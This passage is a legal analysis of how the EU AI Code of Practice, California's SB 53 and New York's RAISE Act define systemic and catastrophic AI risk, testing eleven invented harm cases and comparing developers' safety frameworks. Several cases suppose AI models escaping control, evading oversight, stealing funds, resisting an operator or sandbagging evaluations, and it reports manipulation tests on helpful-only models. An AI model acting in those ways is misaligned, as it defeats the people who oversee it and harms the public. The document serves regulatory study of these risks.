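One reply is that the risk also depends on how often people act on the errors. Suppose they act on 10% of the older model's errors but 30% of the newer one's, because its mistakes are more convincing. People would then act on 4 wrong answers in every 100 from the older model and almost 9 from the newer one. The 10% and 30% are invented, and a provider would have to study its users to get real figures. Hacker and colleagues think this argument offers hallucination "a narrow road" into the definition at best.

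The Code also does not specify a baseline for the comparison. A provider that always compares its new model with the previous one could discard a growing risk every time, because each increase looks small. For example, if each release raises the risk by 10%, five releases raise it by 61%.

**Impact on the EU market.** Large-scale discrimination violates people's rights, but its effect on the market may be indirect and hard to measure. If "market" means only commercial interests, a provider could dismiss the risk for that reason. Hacker and colleagues prefer to read the EU market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. They also argue that discrimination would qualify on economic grounds, since biased hiring stops employers from finding the best workers and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital. They concede that the evidence on whether bias grows as models advance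 is mixed, so the risk could still fail the specificity requirement.

**Spread across the value chain.** If the executives of an AI company used its most capable model internally to gain political power, the harm would not pass through customers' products. The company could therefore argue that this risk cannot spread across the value chain and take it off its list of risks to assess, even though the Code tells signatories to consider concentration of power and defines "use" of a model to include the signatory's own use. The same executives might be the people who approve that decision.

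### What limits the filter

The Code's recital on interpretation makes it harder for companies to exclude a risk on a technicality. Signatories must read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, they must interpret it "in good faith", considering the probability of the harm, its severity and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A company that picked the strictest reading of each test to shorten its list would struggle to show good faith, especially if the harm was severe. But because the recital refers back to the definition that contains the filter, it can favour assessment only in doubtful cases, not when a risk clearly fails the filter.

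The glossary defines "including", and other forms of the word, as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is both a minimum and an indication of what else belongs there. The lists of capabilities and propensities both use "include", so a signatory cannot discard a risk just because it arises from a capability nobody had thought of in 2025. That word does not introduce the three essential characteristics, so the definition broadens the range of risks a signatory must consider without relaxing the characteristics used to filter them.

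Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data, and directs signatories to extrapolate from trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. This makes it harder for a signatory to use the excuse that nobody has yet measured the effect on the market. Similarly, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks, which suggests that a provider cannot demand proof that a risk is systemic before it starts work. Recital 110 of the Act, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, describes systemic risks as including, but not limited to, major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. A signatory would struggle to argue that an accident at a chemical plant is the wrong kind of harm, although it could still argue that an older model would have been just as dangerous.

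### The four specified risks

The signatory does not apply the filter to the four risks in Appendix 1.4. The drafters had already considered the types, nature and sources of risk when they chose these four. Hacker and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between negotiators who wanted to focus on extreme risks and those who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Difference from the state definition |
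|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Covers accidents, and does not require "expert-level" help |
| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Does not require the model to evade anyone |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Covers attacks that a human supervises |
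| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Has no counterpart |

None of the four risks has a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under the Code, the CBRN and cyber offence risks include both significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. A signatory that tests only whether its model helps beginners therefore misses part of the risk, because a model that is useless to a beginner might still help a trained virologist make a pathogen more deadly.

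Some harms may still fall outside these descriptions. Manipulation has to be strategic and aimed at many people or at someone powerful. A chatbot that gradually draws one isolated user into a delusion does not obviously fit, even if the same thing happens to thousands of users separately. The signatory might find that risk through its own search, under public mental health, but the risk would then have to pass the filter. A crude ransomware attack on a village clinic is probably neither large-scale nor sophisticated enough to count as cyber offence.

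### From an identified risk to a decision

The signatory must develop scenarios for how each risk on the list could come about, whether or not it is one of the specified risks. For the trading crash, one scenario might start with a false news report and another with a faulty model update. The Code lets the signatory decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, as long as both the number and the detail are appropriate.

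The signatory then gathers outside information about the risk and evaluates the model. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities and properties that emerge only in use. For example, a fixed test might check whether an agent sells when it reads a particular headline. An open-ended test could put hundreds of agents in a simulated market under varying conditions, and might reveal that they start copying one another's orders even if no one had thought to test for that.

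However, open-ended testing is a limited safeguard. Measure 3.2 requires it for each identified systemic risk, to improve understanding of that risk. It does not require separate open-ended testing for a harm that the signatory has already discarded, so someone would have to notice signs of that harm while studying something else.

Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests. Evaluators have to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They must match the skill of a malicious user in the scenario and the tools the model is likely to have in real products. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing for most risks and methods. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the subject, which might mean a PhD or three years' work in the field.

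Of the Code's duties, risk modelling comes closest to requiring someone to examine a harm pathway. The glossary defines it as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. In the earlier water utility example, a model talks an employee into revealing a password and then tampers with the treatment controls. This is an attack on critical infrastructure, so a large enough version belongs under cyber offence. A team that modelled the pathway from the beginning would need an estimate of how often the model obtains the password, and would find that the cyber tests did not provide one. But the signatory chooses the scenarios on which the modelling is based, so the team may not consider this pathway.

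Next, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a simple rating such as "moderate". To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the signatory applies criteria from its own framework and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people or the model might get around. If a risk is unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the signatory must take measures such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then repeat the process from the identification stage.

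### Lighter treatment for unlisted risks

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory must define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. These tiers are measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, and they must include at least one level that the model has not reached. For any other risk, the signatory may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The exception has a good reason: the danger of a trading crash depends heavily on how many firms use the same model, which a scale of capabilities would not measure. But the alternative criteria do not have to be measurable. A signatory might write that it will accept the risk if a panel of economists considers a severe crash unlikely. An outsider would find it much harder to show that the signatory had broken this rule than to show that a model had exceeded a set score on a test.

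The exception also removes two other duties in Measure 1.1, which apply only where tiers exist. A signatory's framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. For a cyber risk, the AI Office can therefore see what the company plans to do at the next tier and roughly when it expects to get there, but it may not see either for the risk of a trading crash.

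An unlisted risk that remains after the filter must formally go through the rest of the process in full, including scenarios, state-of-the-art evaluations, modelling and an estimate, just as the four listed risks do. But the Code calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so a signatory that considers an unlisted risk small can do less work on it.

### Outside evaluators and the exemptions

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model for each identified systemic risk. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. They need expertise in the risk and experience testing models, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require outside evaluation, and developers only have to disclose how they use third parties.

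There are two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The reference model will normally have gone through the Code's full process, but a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can also serve, even if it was never assessed under the Code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

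The second exemption applies when a signatory looks for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. The signatory must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption probably matters most for unlisted risks. Several organisations can test a model's cyber skills, but far fewer people have tested whether a model could help someone concentrate political power. The signatory must justify using either exemption in the Model Report.

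After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This gives outsiders a chance to contradict the company's assessment. But like the pre-release duty, this one is tied to the risks the company has identified, and the company does not have to invite anyone to look for risks it dismissed.

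### What the AI Office learns about rejected risks

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the process the signatory used to search for unlisted risks, the results of that process, and the systemic risks it found, with a justification. It does not expressly require a list of the risks the signatory considered and rejected. A company could therefore describe its method, report that it found only the four specified risks, and never mention that it had considered discrimination or a trading crash.

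The AI Office would have grounds to object. The measure requires the results of identification and "any information relevant to understanding them". It introduces the specific items with "including", so they are only a minimum. A result of "no further risks" is hard to understand without knowing what the company ruled out and why. This argument relies on the wording, though, and a signatory could answer that the drafters would have asked for rejected risks if they had wanted them.

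The Office could also learn of a dropped risk through Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show on request that they followed the Code. Dropping a serious risk from the list is surely a key decision. But the Office has to know to ask, and the company does not have to keep these records in one place. The public learns even less, because signatories publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

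### How demanding lawyers think the duty is

Legal commentators disagree less about the four specified risks than about the risks the Code leaves unlisted. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act lets private companies make the key decisions about what systemic risk includes, and that it may give only the appearance of regulatory action. The Code partly answers this criticism, since signatories cannot exclude specified risks such as cyber offence or loss of control. The criticism still holds for unlisted risks, because the company compiles the candidates, filters them and sets the standard of acceptability.

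Carey also argues that a dangerous system that a company builds from a model may escape close oversight if its use is not on the Act's high-risk list. The Code narrows this gap by requiring signatories to consider how others will foreseeably integrate their models. Gardhouse and colleagues call the Code's approach to performance failures "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive", but point out that model providers usually cannot see harms that depend on the setting in which someone deploys an agent. For example, a provider can test a model with the tools a hospital is likely to give it, but will not know how tired the staff who check its answers will be.

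Hacker and colleagues are more worried about the risks that signatories can leave out. They think the route through Measure 2.1 leaves it uncertain whether companies and the AI Office will consider discrimination, hallucination and environmental harm at all. They want the EU to drop the link to the most advanced models and the requirement of a market impact. Karathanasis, writing about a draft of the Code, asked whether providers would exploit such ambiguities. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI* singles out "high-impact" and "significant impact" in its abstract as terms that could cause confusion about a risk's source and extent.

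The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, published in April 2026, is the first scholarly commentary on this part of the Act and includes a chapter on Article 55 by Hannes Bastians and Madalina Nicolai. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), it aims to give the strongest arguments for competing readings rather than promote one reading throughout. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. A signatory that discards a risk can therefore often find a reasonable argument for doing so, and the AI Office may have to show that its own reading is better before it can insist on an assessment.

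## Eleven harms tested against the three texts

Eleven invented cases show how the tests apply to whole events. In each case, the company behind the model is a large frontier developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it owes every duty in the three texts. The verdicts under New York's act apply from 1 January 2027.

A quick reading of the three texts gives mostly correct results, although small changes in the facts would reverse several of them. On that reading, four cases fall inside the state definition of catastrophic risk: an attack with a pathogen (case 1), an unsupervised cyberattack (3), a theft by an escaped model (8) and a lethal loss of control inside a company (11). The Code names cases 1, 3 and 8, plus a cyberattack that humans direct (2) and the manipulation of an election (7). It leaves the company to identify five others itself, and it may not cover case 11 at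 all.

### Weapons (cases 1 and 4)

In case 1, a novice follows a model's expert guidance, releases a pathogen and kills 5,000 people. All three texts require an assessment of this harm. It qualifies under the two state laws because the toll is a hundred times their minimum, the deaths come from one release, and the model helped with a biological weapon (test W). Under the Code it is a CBRN risk, so the company must assess it regardless of which risks it identifies in its own search.

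An accident might fall outside the state definition. Suppose the novice only wanted to see whether he could grow the pathogen, and it escaped from his garage. Under the state laws, the harm must involve help with creating or releasing a "weapon", and a culture that nobody meant to use as one may not count. The Code covers accidents as well as attacks.

If the pathogen killed exactly 50 people and seriously injured nobody else, the harm would fall one person short of the state threshold. Serious injuries also count, so one survivor with permanent lung damage would be enough to meet it. Many pathogens make more people seriously ill than they kill, so the difference between 50 and 51 deaths would rarely decide a case like this.

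It matters even less before the event. The definition in AGORA's text of SB 53 concerns a risk that a model "will materially contribute" to the harm, and no developer can forecast a death toll to the nearest person. If its best estimate for an attack is 40 deaths, but it sees a one-in-four chance of 80 or more, the chance of passing 50 is at least one in four, which is surely material. The exact count matters afterwards, when the developer decides whether it must report a critical safety incident. Even then, if an attack could have killed hundreds but killed exactly 50, a regulator could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised.

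In case 4, a group plans a bombing with a model's help, uses conventional explosives and kills 80 people. The death toll is high enough, but conventional explosives don't meet test W, humans are in charge and the model does not evade anyone's control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that some lists add explosives to the four CBRN categories (CBRNE). Neither the two state laws nor the Code adds them.

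If the bomb contained radioactive material, all three texts would cover the attack. The case is harder to classify if the bomb bursts a chlorine tank and the gas kills the victims. The Code's description of CBRN risk includes "related weapons or materials", which fits reasonably well. Under the state laws, someone would have to argue that the attackers turned the tank into a chemical weapon by using it to poison people. The company could reply that the bomb was the weapon and the tank was only its target.

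The Code leaves each company to decide, when it identifies risks, whether to include ordinary bombs. Appendix 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" alongside CBRN capabilities as a source of risk, so a signatory should at least consider explosives. It could then drop the risk by arguing that older models and books give similar help, and that one bombing barely affects the EU market. However, an advanced model might help amateurs solve the problems that make their attacks fail. The systemic risk would then be an increase in successful bombings across Europe, which is much larger than one attack with 80 victims.

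Testing could settle the argument, but a company that drops explosives at the search stage may never collect the evidence for keeping them on its list. Probably no one will assess case 4 under any of the three texts.

### Cyberattacks with and without supervision (cases 2 and 3)

In case 2, a criminal gang directs a model through a cyberattack that does $3 billion of damage. In case 3, an unsupervised agent carries out the same attack. The Code lists both under cyber offence. The state definition covers only case 3, because test A excludes attacks with meaningful human supervision.

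Real attacks can be harder to classify. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, including whether to move from scouting a network to breaking into it, and what data to take. This seems to be meaningful supervision, because the operators controlled the steps that mattered most to the victims and could have stopped each attack before it did harm. That puts the campaign closer to case 2, although one could object that someone who makes six decisions during thousands of automated actions has little idea what the model is doing in between.

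The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face looks more like case 3. If nobody meaningfully supervised the agents, their conduct meets test A. The intrusion would meet the whole definition only if it also caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

That condition can also decide case 3. If the $3 billion consists of $800 million in destroyed data and equipment and $2.2 billion in sales that companies lost while their systems were down, the harm would probably fall below the threshold, because lost sales probably do not count.

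A developer cannot know in advance how closely future attackers will supervise its model. If it assesses unsupervised attacks, as the state laws expect, it will also learn something about case 2, because both use many of the same skills. But a test of the model on its own can badly understate what a gang could do with it. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and the model completes each one 90% of the time. Working alone, it succeeds with probability

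0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

Now add a skilled hacker who repairs nine out of ten failures. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

The figures are invented and assume the steps are independent. A developer in this position could report the 12% to California without ever measuring the 82%. The Code requires the developer's tests to match the abilities of the attackers in its scenarios, so a competent evaluator would try pairing the model with a hacker.

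Two small doubts remain about the results under the Code, both over its description of cyber offence. First, the description covers attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated, and the gang might have used one crude trick on thousands of companies. However, it expressly includes "attack scaling" and lower barriers to entry, so a signatory would struggle to leave such an attack out. Second, the description refers to "enabling" attacks, which fits a tool better than an agent acting alone. But if nobody told the agent to attack, the signatory would have to assess the case as loss of control anyway.

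### A theft by an escaped model (case 8)

In case 8, a model escapes its developer's control and steals $1.2 billion. The case meets two of the state conduct tests because the model evades control (E) and commits theft without supervision (A). The Code calls this risk loss of control.

The result under the state laws is less certain if the model steals $600 million from one bank in March and $600 million from another in May. Under test A, each theft is separate conduct, and the company could argue that neither incident reaches $1 billion. Test E gives a better reason to add the losses together, because it requires the loss to arise from a single incident involving a model that evades control, and both losses arise from one escape. That argument is weaker if the developer regained control in April and the model then escaped again.

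As with the death toll, the developer must assess the risk without knowing these details. An escaped model that could steal $600 million twice could probably steal $1.2 billion in a single theft. The developer should therefore treat the whole pathway as a catastrophic risk, even if a court might later count the thefts separately.

The laws also set no date for valuing stolen property. If the model steals cryptocurrency that loses 20% of its value before anyone notices, the loss is $1.2 billion if valued on the day of the theft but $960 million if valued on the day of discovery. Both states disregard falls in the value of equity, but stolen shares should still count because the owners have lost the shares themselves.

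### Errors in hospitals and on a power grid (cases 5 and 9)

Chin distinguishes risks where a model succeeds at something people do not want from risks where it fails at something they do want. The state definition mostly covers the first kind: expert help with a weapon, a competently executed crime or a successful escape. Cases 5 and 9 are of the second kind, and neither meets the definition.

In case 5, a model makes the same dosing error in 300 hospitals and kills 600 patients, never more than three at once. A dosing error is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct, however many patients die at once, so it makes no difference whether the deaths count as a "single incident". That question could be argued either way, because one error caused all the deaths but they happened in 300 places at different times.

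In case 9, an operator supervises a model that helps run a power grid. The model misreads a sensor and cuts off the power, and 70 people die. The case would fail test A even without the operator's supervision, because the model made a mistake and did not commit a murder or a cyberattack.

The verdict would change if the model resisted the operator's attempts to restore power, because it would then be evading its user's control. Suppose 40 people died before it resisted and 30 afterwards. The better reading is that all 70 count, because the deaths have to arise from an incident "involving" a model that evades control, and the blackout was a single incident. The company could argue that only the 30 later deaths count, which would leave the toll below the threshold.

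Under the Code, whether a company must assess either case depends on its own search for risks. It must consider public health and critical infrastructure, among other areas, and the Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of risk. But a risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a company can point out that weaker models misread sensors and miscalculate doses more often.

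However, a grid operator would give the job only to a model good enough to trust, which connects the risk of this accident to advanced capabilities. The argument is strong for the grid but weaker for the hospitals, because even simple software can calculate a dose, and a much older system could make the same error.

Case 9, in which a model cuts off the power when its operator wants it on, probably does not count as loss of control, one of the specified risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. The operator could still correct the model or switch it off. The model is not following directions reliably, but if that were enough, nearly every serious malfunction would be a specified risk.

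After the deaths, the Code requires more of the company than the state laws do. A signatory must send its first report within two days if its model caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends may not count as irreversible, and then the ten-day deadline for deaths applies. Signatories can also combine similar incidents in one report, so the AI Office might see the hospital deaths as a pattern.

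Someone must first notice the pattern, and a hospital with two unexplained deaths may not suspect the software. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to check outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. In California and New York, the developer must report a death caused by "loss of control", which probably does not include an ordinary error.

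### Markets, elections and governments (cases 6, 7 and 10)

In case 6, trading agents built on AI models all sell at once, and shares lose $200 billion in value. The loss is 200 times the state threshold, but none of it counts because both states exclude falls in the value of equity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

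Even without the exclusion, the crash would fall outside the definition, because selling shares is not a listed crime. If unsupervised agents instead deceived other traders with fake orders and took $1.5 billion in cash from them, that would arguably be theft by false pretense, and the cash is property. The company would then have to assess the fraud but not the $200 billion crash.

Under the Code, the company should identify the crash in its search for risks, and a crash on European exchanges would obviously affect the EU market. It is harder to say which company is responsible. Chin describes multi-agent risks in which nobody can trace the harm to a single agent. If five companies' models each run a fifth of the trading agents, each company might correctly conclude that its own agents could not cause a crash alone.

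Chin suggests mapping the interactions between agents, but a company cannot easily map agents that run on its competitors' models. Even so, the Code lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, so a signatory must do more than test its own model in isolation. The crash also affects the EU market more directly than the bombing in case 4, so it should be harder to exclude from the assessment.

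In case 7, personalised messages from a model sway an election. The Code lists this as harmful manipulation, but the state definition does not cover it. That would remain true even if the election result led to riots that killed 60 people, because the model would still have done none of the things the definition lists.

Influence that nobody planned may not count as manipulation under the Code, because the manipulation has to be strategic. If 50 million voters use a chatbot that slightly favours one party, and it changes the votes of 1% of them, it could shift 500,000 votes without any strategy behind it. The company would then have to identify this in its own search for risks, as a risk to democratic processes. It is also unclear whether a campaign that sends truthful, personalised letters counts as manipulation. The Code lists persuasion separately from deception, so telling the truth is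 not a complete defence, but an honest argument does not obviously distort anyone's beliefs.

In case 10, a small group uses models to seize a government. If nobody dies and no property is lost, the state definition does not apply. If soldiers kill 500 people, the death toll meets the threshold, but test A still fails because humans gave the orders. The definition would cover the deaths if the group instead sent out armed drones and let a model choose the targets without supervision, because a human who did the same would be committing murder. As in case 2, the definition does not cover plotters who keep close control of their models.

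The state laws' exclusion for lawful federal activity could complicate the assessment if the plotters already hold federal office. A coup is not lawful, but they would probably claim that it was. A developer assessing the risk would have to decide how much weight to give that claim before any court had ruled on it.

The Code tells signatories to consider concentration of power. This risk seems specific to advanced models, because a weak model would be of little use to people plotting a coup. A coup in an EU country would clearly affect the EU market, but one in a small country elsewhere might not, so a signatory could drop that version of the risk.

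The specified risks cover parts of the coup in case 10. An attack on the capital's communications would be cyber offence, and an effort to win over generals with personalised deception would be harmful manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers". But the plotters might also use models to replace the officials and police who refused to cooperate, and no specified risk covers that. The company could test the first two abilities thoroughly without considering whether someone could combine all three. The Code therefore requires the company to assess some of the steps, but whether it assesses the coup as a whole depends on the company's own search for risks.

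### A model that never leaves the company (case 11)

In case 11, a company uses a model only internally and never releases it on the EU market. The model evades the company's oversight, and 60 people die. SB 53 covers this because it includes internal use and the model evaded its developer's control.

Case 11 is a catastrophic risk in both California and New York, but New York might have no power over the company. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act covers only models with a link to the state, so a company that built the model in California and ran it in Oregon would have no duty under the act, even if all 60 victims lived in New York. SB 53 has no such clause.

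The EU's answer is much less certain. The AI Act's duties under Article 55 apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market, but the legal meaning of that phrase is wider than the ordinary one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a model used only internally still counts if that use is essential for providing a product or service to other people, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. If the company's unreleased model approves every payment on a service it sells in France, for example, the company may have placed the model on the market even though no customer has used it directly.

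*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes another way the Act could cover a model used internally. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. An internal agent usually needs tools and access to the company's computers, so it will nearly always be part of a system. The model could therefore fall under the Act if staff in Dublin use the system, but this reasoning does not seem to apply if all the staff and servers are in California and nothing they produce reaches Europe.

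There are serious arguments on the other side. Article 2 of the Act mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but only "placing on the market" for models, which suggests lawmakers meant to treat models differently. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect anyone's rights.

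That last exemption is awkward to apply to case 11. If the victims were in the EU, the model plainly affected their rights. Before the accident, however, the company may have believed that nobody outside was in danger. It would have had to assess that risk to find out whether it was exempt from assessing it.

A company might also rely on the Act's exception for models it develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exception narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so they can study deception would probably qualify, but a model that helps build the company's next commercial model would not. Pistillo concedes that the comparison has limits, since some pure science is done on an enormous scale, and concludes that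 whether the Act applies to internal use remains an open question.

Whether a company must assess a model may also depend on its plans for releasing it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects the provider to assess systemic risk throughout that life. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to the system card that Pistillo cites. Under the Commission's approach, a provider that plans a European release should be assessing the model during such a period. If the provider decides never to release the model, that duty seems to disappear, although the model is just as dangerous. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, so the guidelines do not settle the point.

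### The verdicts

The letters in the table refer to the tests in the state definition, and "search" means the Code leaves the risk to the company's own search and filter.

| Case | State definition | EU Code | A change that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pathogen with expert help, 5,000 dead | Inside (W) | Named: CBRN | State: the release is an accident |
| 2. Cyberattack that a gang directs, $3 billion | Outside (fails A) | Named: cyber offence | State: the gang stops supervising |
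| 3. Unsupervised cyberattack, $3 billion | Inside (A) | Named: cyber offence | State: most of the cost is lost sales |
| 4. Conventional bombing, 80 dead | Outside (fails W, A and E) | Search, and easy to drop | Both: the bomb contains radioactive material |
| 5. Dosing error, 600 dead | Outside (fails W, A and E; S is doubtful) | Search, and fairly easy to drop | Code: only advanced models could make the error |
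| 6. Trading crash, $200 billion in share value | Outside (fails P, W, A and E) | Search, and harder to drop | State: agents defraud traders of more than $1 billion |
| 7. Persuasion sways an election | Outside (fails I and P) | Named: harmful manipulation | Code: nobody planned the influence |
| 8. Escaped model steals $1.2 billion | Inside (A and E) | Named: loss of control | State: two escapes, with $600 million stolen each time |
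| 9. Supervised model blacks out a grid, 70 dead | Outside (fails W, A and E) | Search, with good arguments for keeping it | State: the model resists its operator |
| 10. Small group seizes a government | Outside (fails A, and I and P if bloodless) | Some steps named, the rest left to the search | State: unsupervised drones kill more than 50 people |
| 11. Internal model evades oversight, 60 dead | Inside (E), but New York's act needs a link to the state | Uncertain | EU: the company needs the model to provide a service in Europe |

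The eleven cases were chosen to test the edges of the three texts, so the table shows where the gaps are but not how often harms fall into them. The state definition covers four of the cases, but it would cover six if two more pathogen attacks replaced the dosing error and the blackout. The count also doesn't reflect how likely or how large each harm is. If attacks like case 1 are likely enough, a text that covers only them could protect more people than one that covers the other ten cases.

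## What developers assess in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built their legal compliance around the Code's four specified risks, and neither has publicly added a fifth. As far as the public can see, then, neither company assesses the cases that the Code leaves companies to identify for themselves, such as the trading crash and the blackout. Their work on the four specified risks is also uneven. Anthropic has measured how well its models can run a covert influence campaign, while OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

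### One document for the law and one for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework for regulators and another that they follow voluntarily. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to the *System Card* (2026), the technical report Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the framework covers both SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers both, as the company's frontier AI framework in California and the public summary of its framework under the Code.

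Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. The company's compliance framework adds cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation.

A promise in the compliance framework is enforceable under SB 53, but the same promise in a voluntary policy probably is not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. If a threshold appears only in the voluntary policy, the company can change it without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for a revised framework.

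The public sees only part of what companies assess. It may see more through SB 53's transparency reports than through the Code's Model Reports, which go to the AI Office. A system card can serve as a transparency report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Life Institute notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules. An assessment that the public cannot find may therefore be unpublished or not yet due.

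### Which risks have a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compared eight companies' policies with Measure 2.1 of the Code. It listed frameworks for five of them, dated between April and September 2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's predate the finished Code. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, which the comparison left out, date from February 2025. Since January 2026, every developer above the state thresholds has had to publish a framework, so the 2025 entries below may understate what those companies do now.

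| Developer | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Threshold and results | Threshold, results and outside tests of safeguards | Threshold and results | Threshold and results | Automated AI research: threshold, results and outside tests |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Threshold and risk estimate | Threshold and results | Threshold, mostly exploratory, and risk estimate | No public threshold | None in its compliance framework |
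| Google DeepMind, 2025–26 (thresholds only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research |
| xAI, August 2025 (thresholds only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 (thresholds only) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "autonomy" | No | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 (thresholds only) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Automated AI research |
| Meta, July 2025 (thresholds only) | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No |

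Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework sets thresholds for all four specified risks and for automated AI research, according to Future AGI, a vendor of AI tools. Google also added lower "tracked" levels in 2026 to give earlier warning.

A developer can set a threshold for CBRN weapons and still give the four kinds unequal attention. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it is still developing its threat models for nuclear and radiological risks. It would therefore know much less about a radioactive version of the bomb in case 4 than about a pathogen.

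OpenAI's published compliance framework may have too few cyber tiers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its voluntary framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That closely matches the third and highest cyber tier in the compliance framework. If the two levels are equivalent, OpenAI needs a fourth tier, because the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached.

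OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### How fully developers assess manipulation

Anthropic defines two levels of ability. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

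To test this, Anthropic placed its models in a simulated set of social media platforms and told them to run a campaign lasting several weeks. A model could acquire accounts, publish posts and track its results. The simulation banned accounts and limited activity so that Anthropic could see whether the model adapted. In one scenario the goal was to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it was to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have less training to refuse harmful requests, and ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty.

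| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression, median out of 32 | Polarisation, median out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
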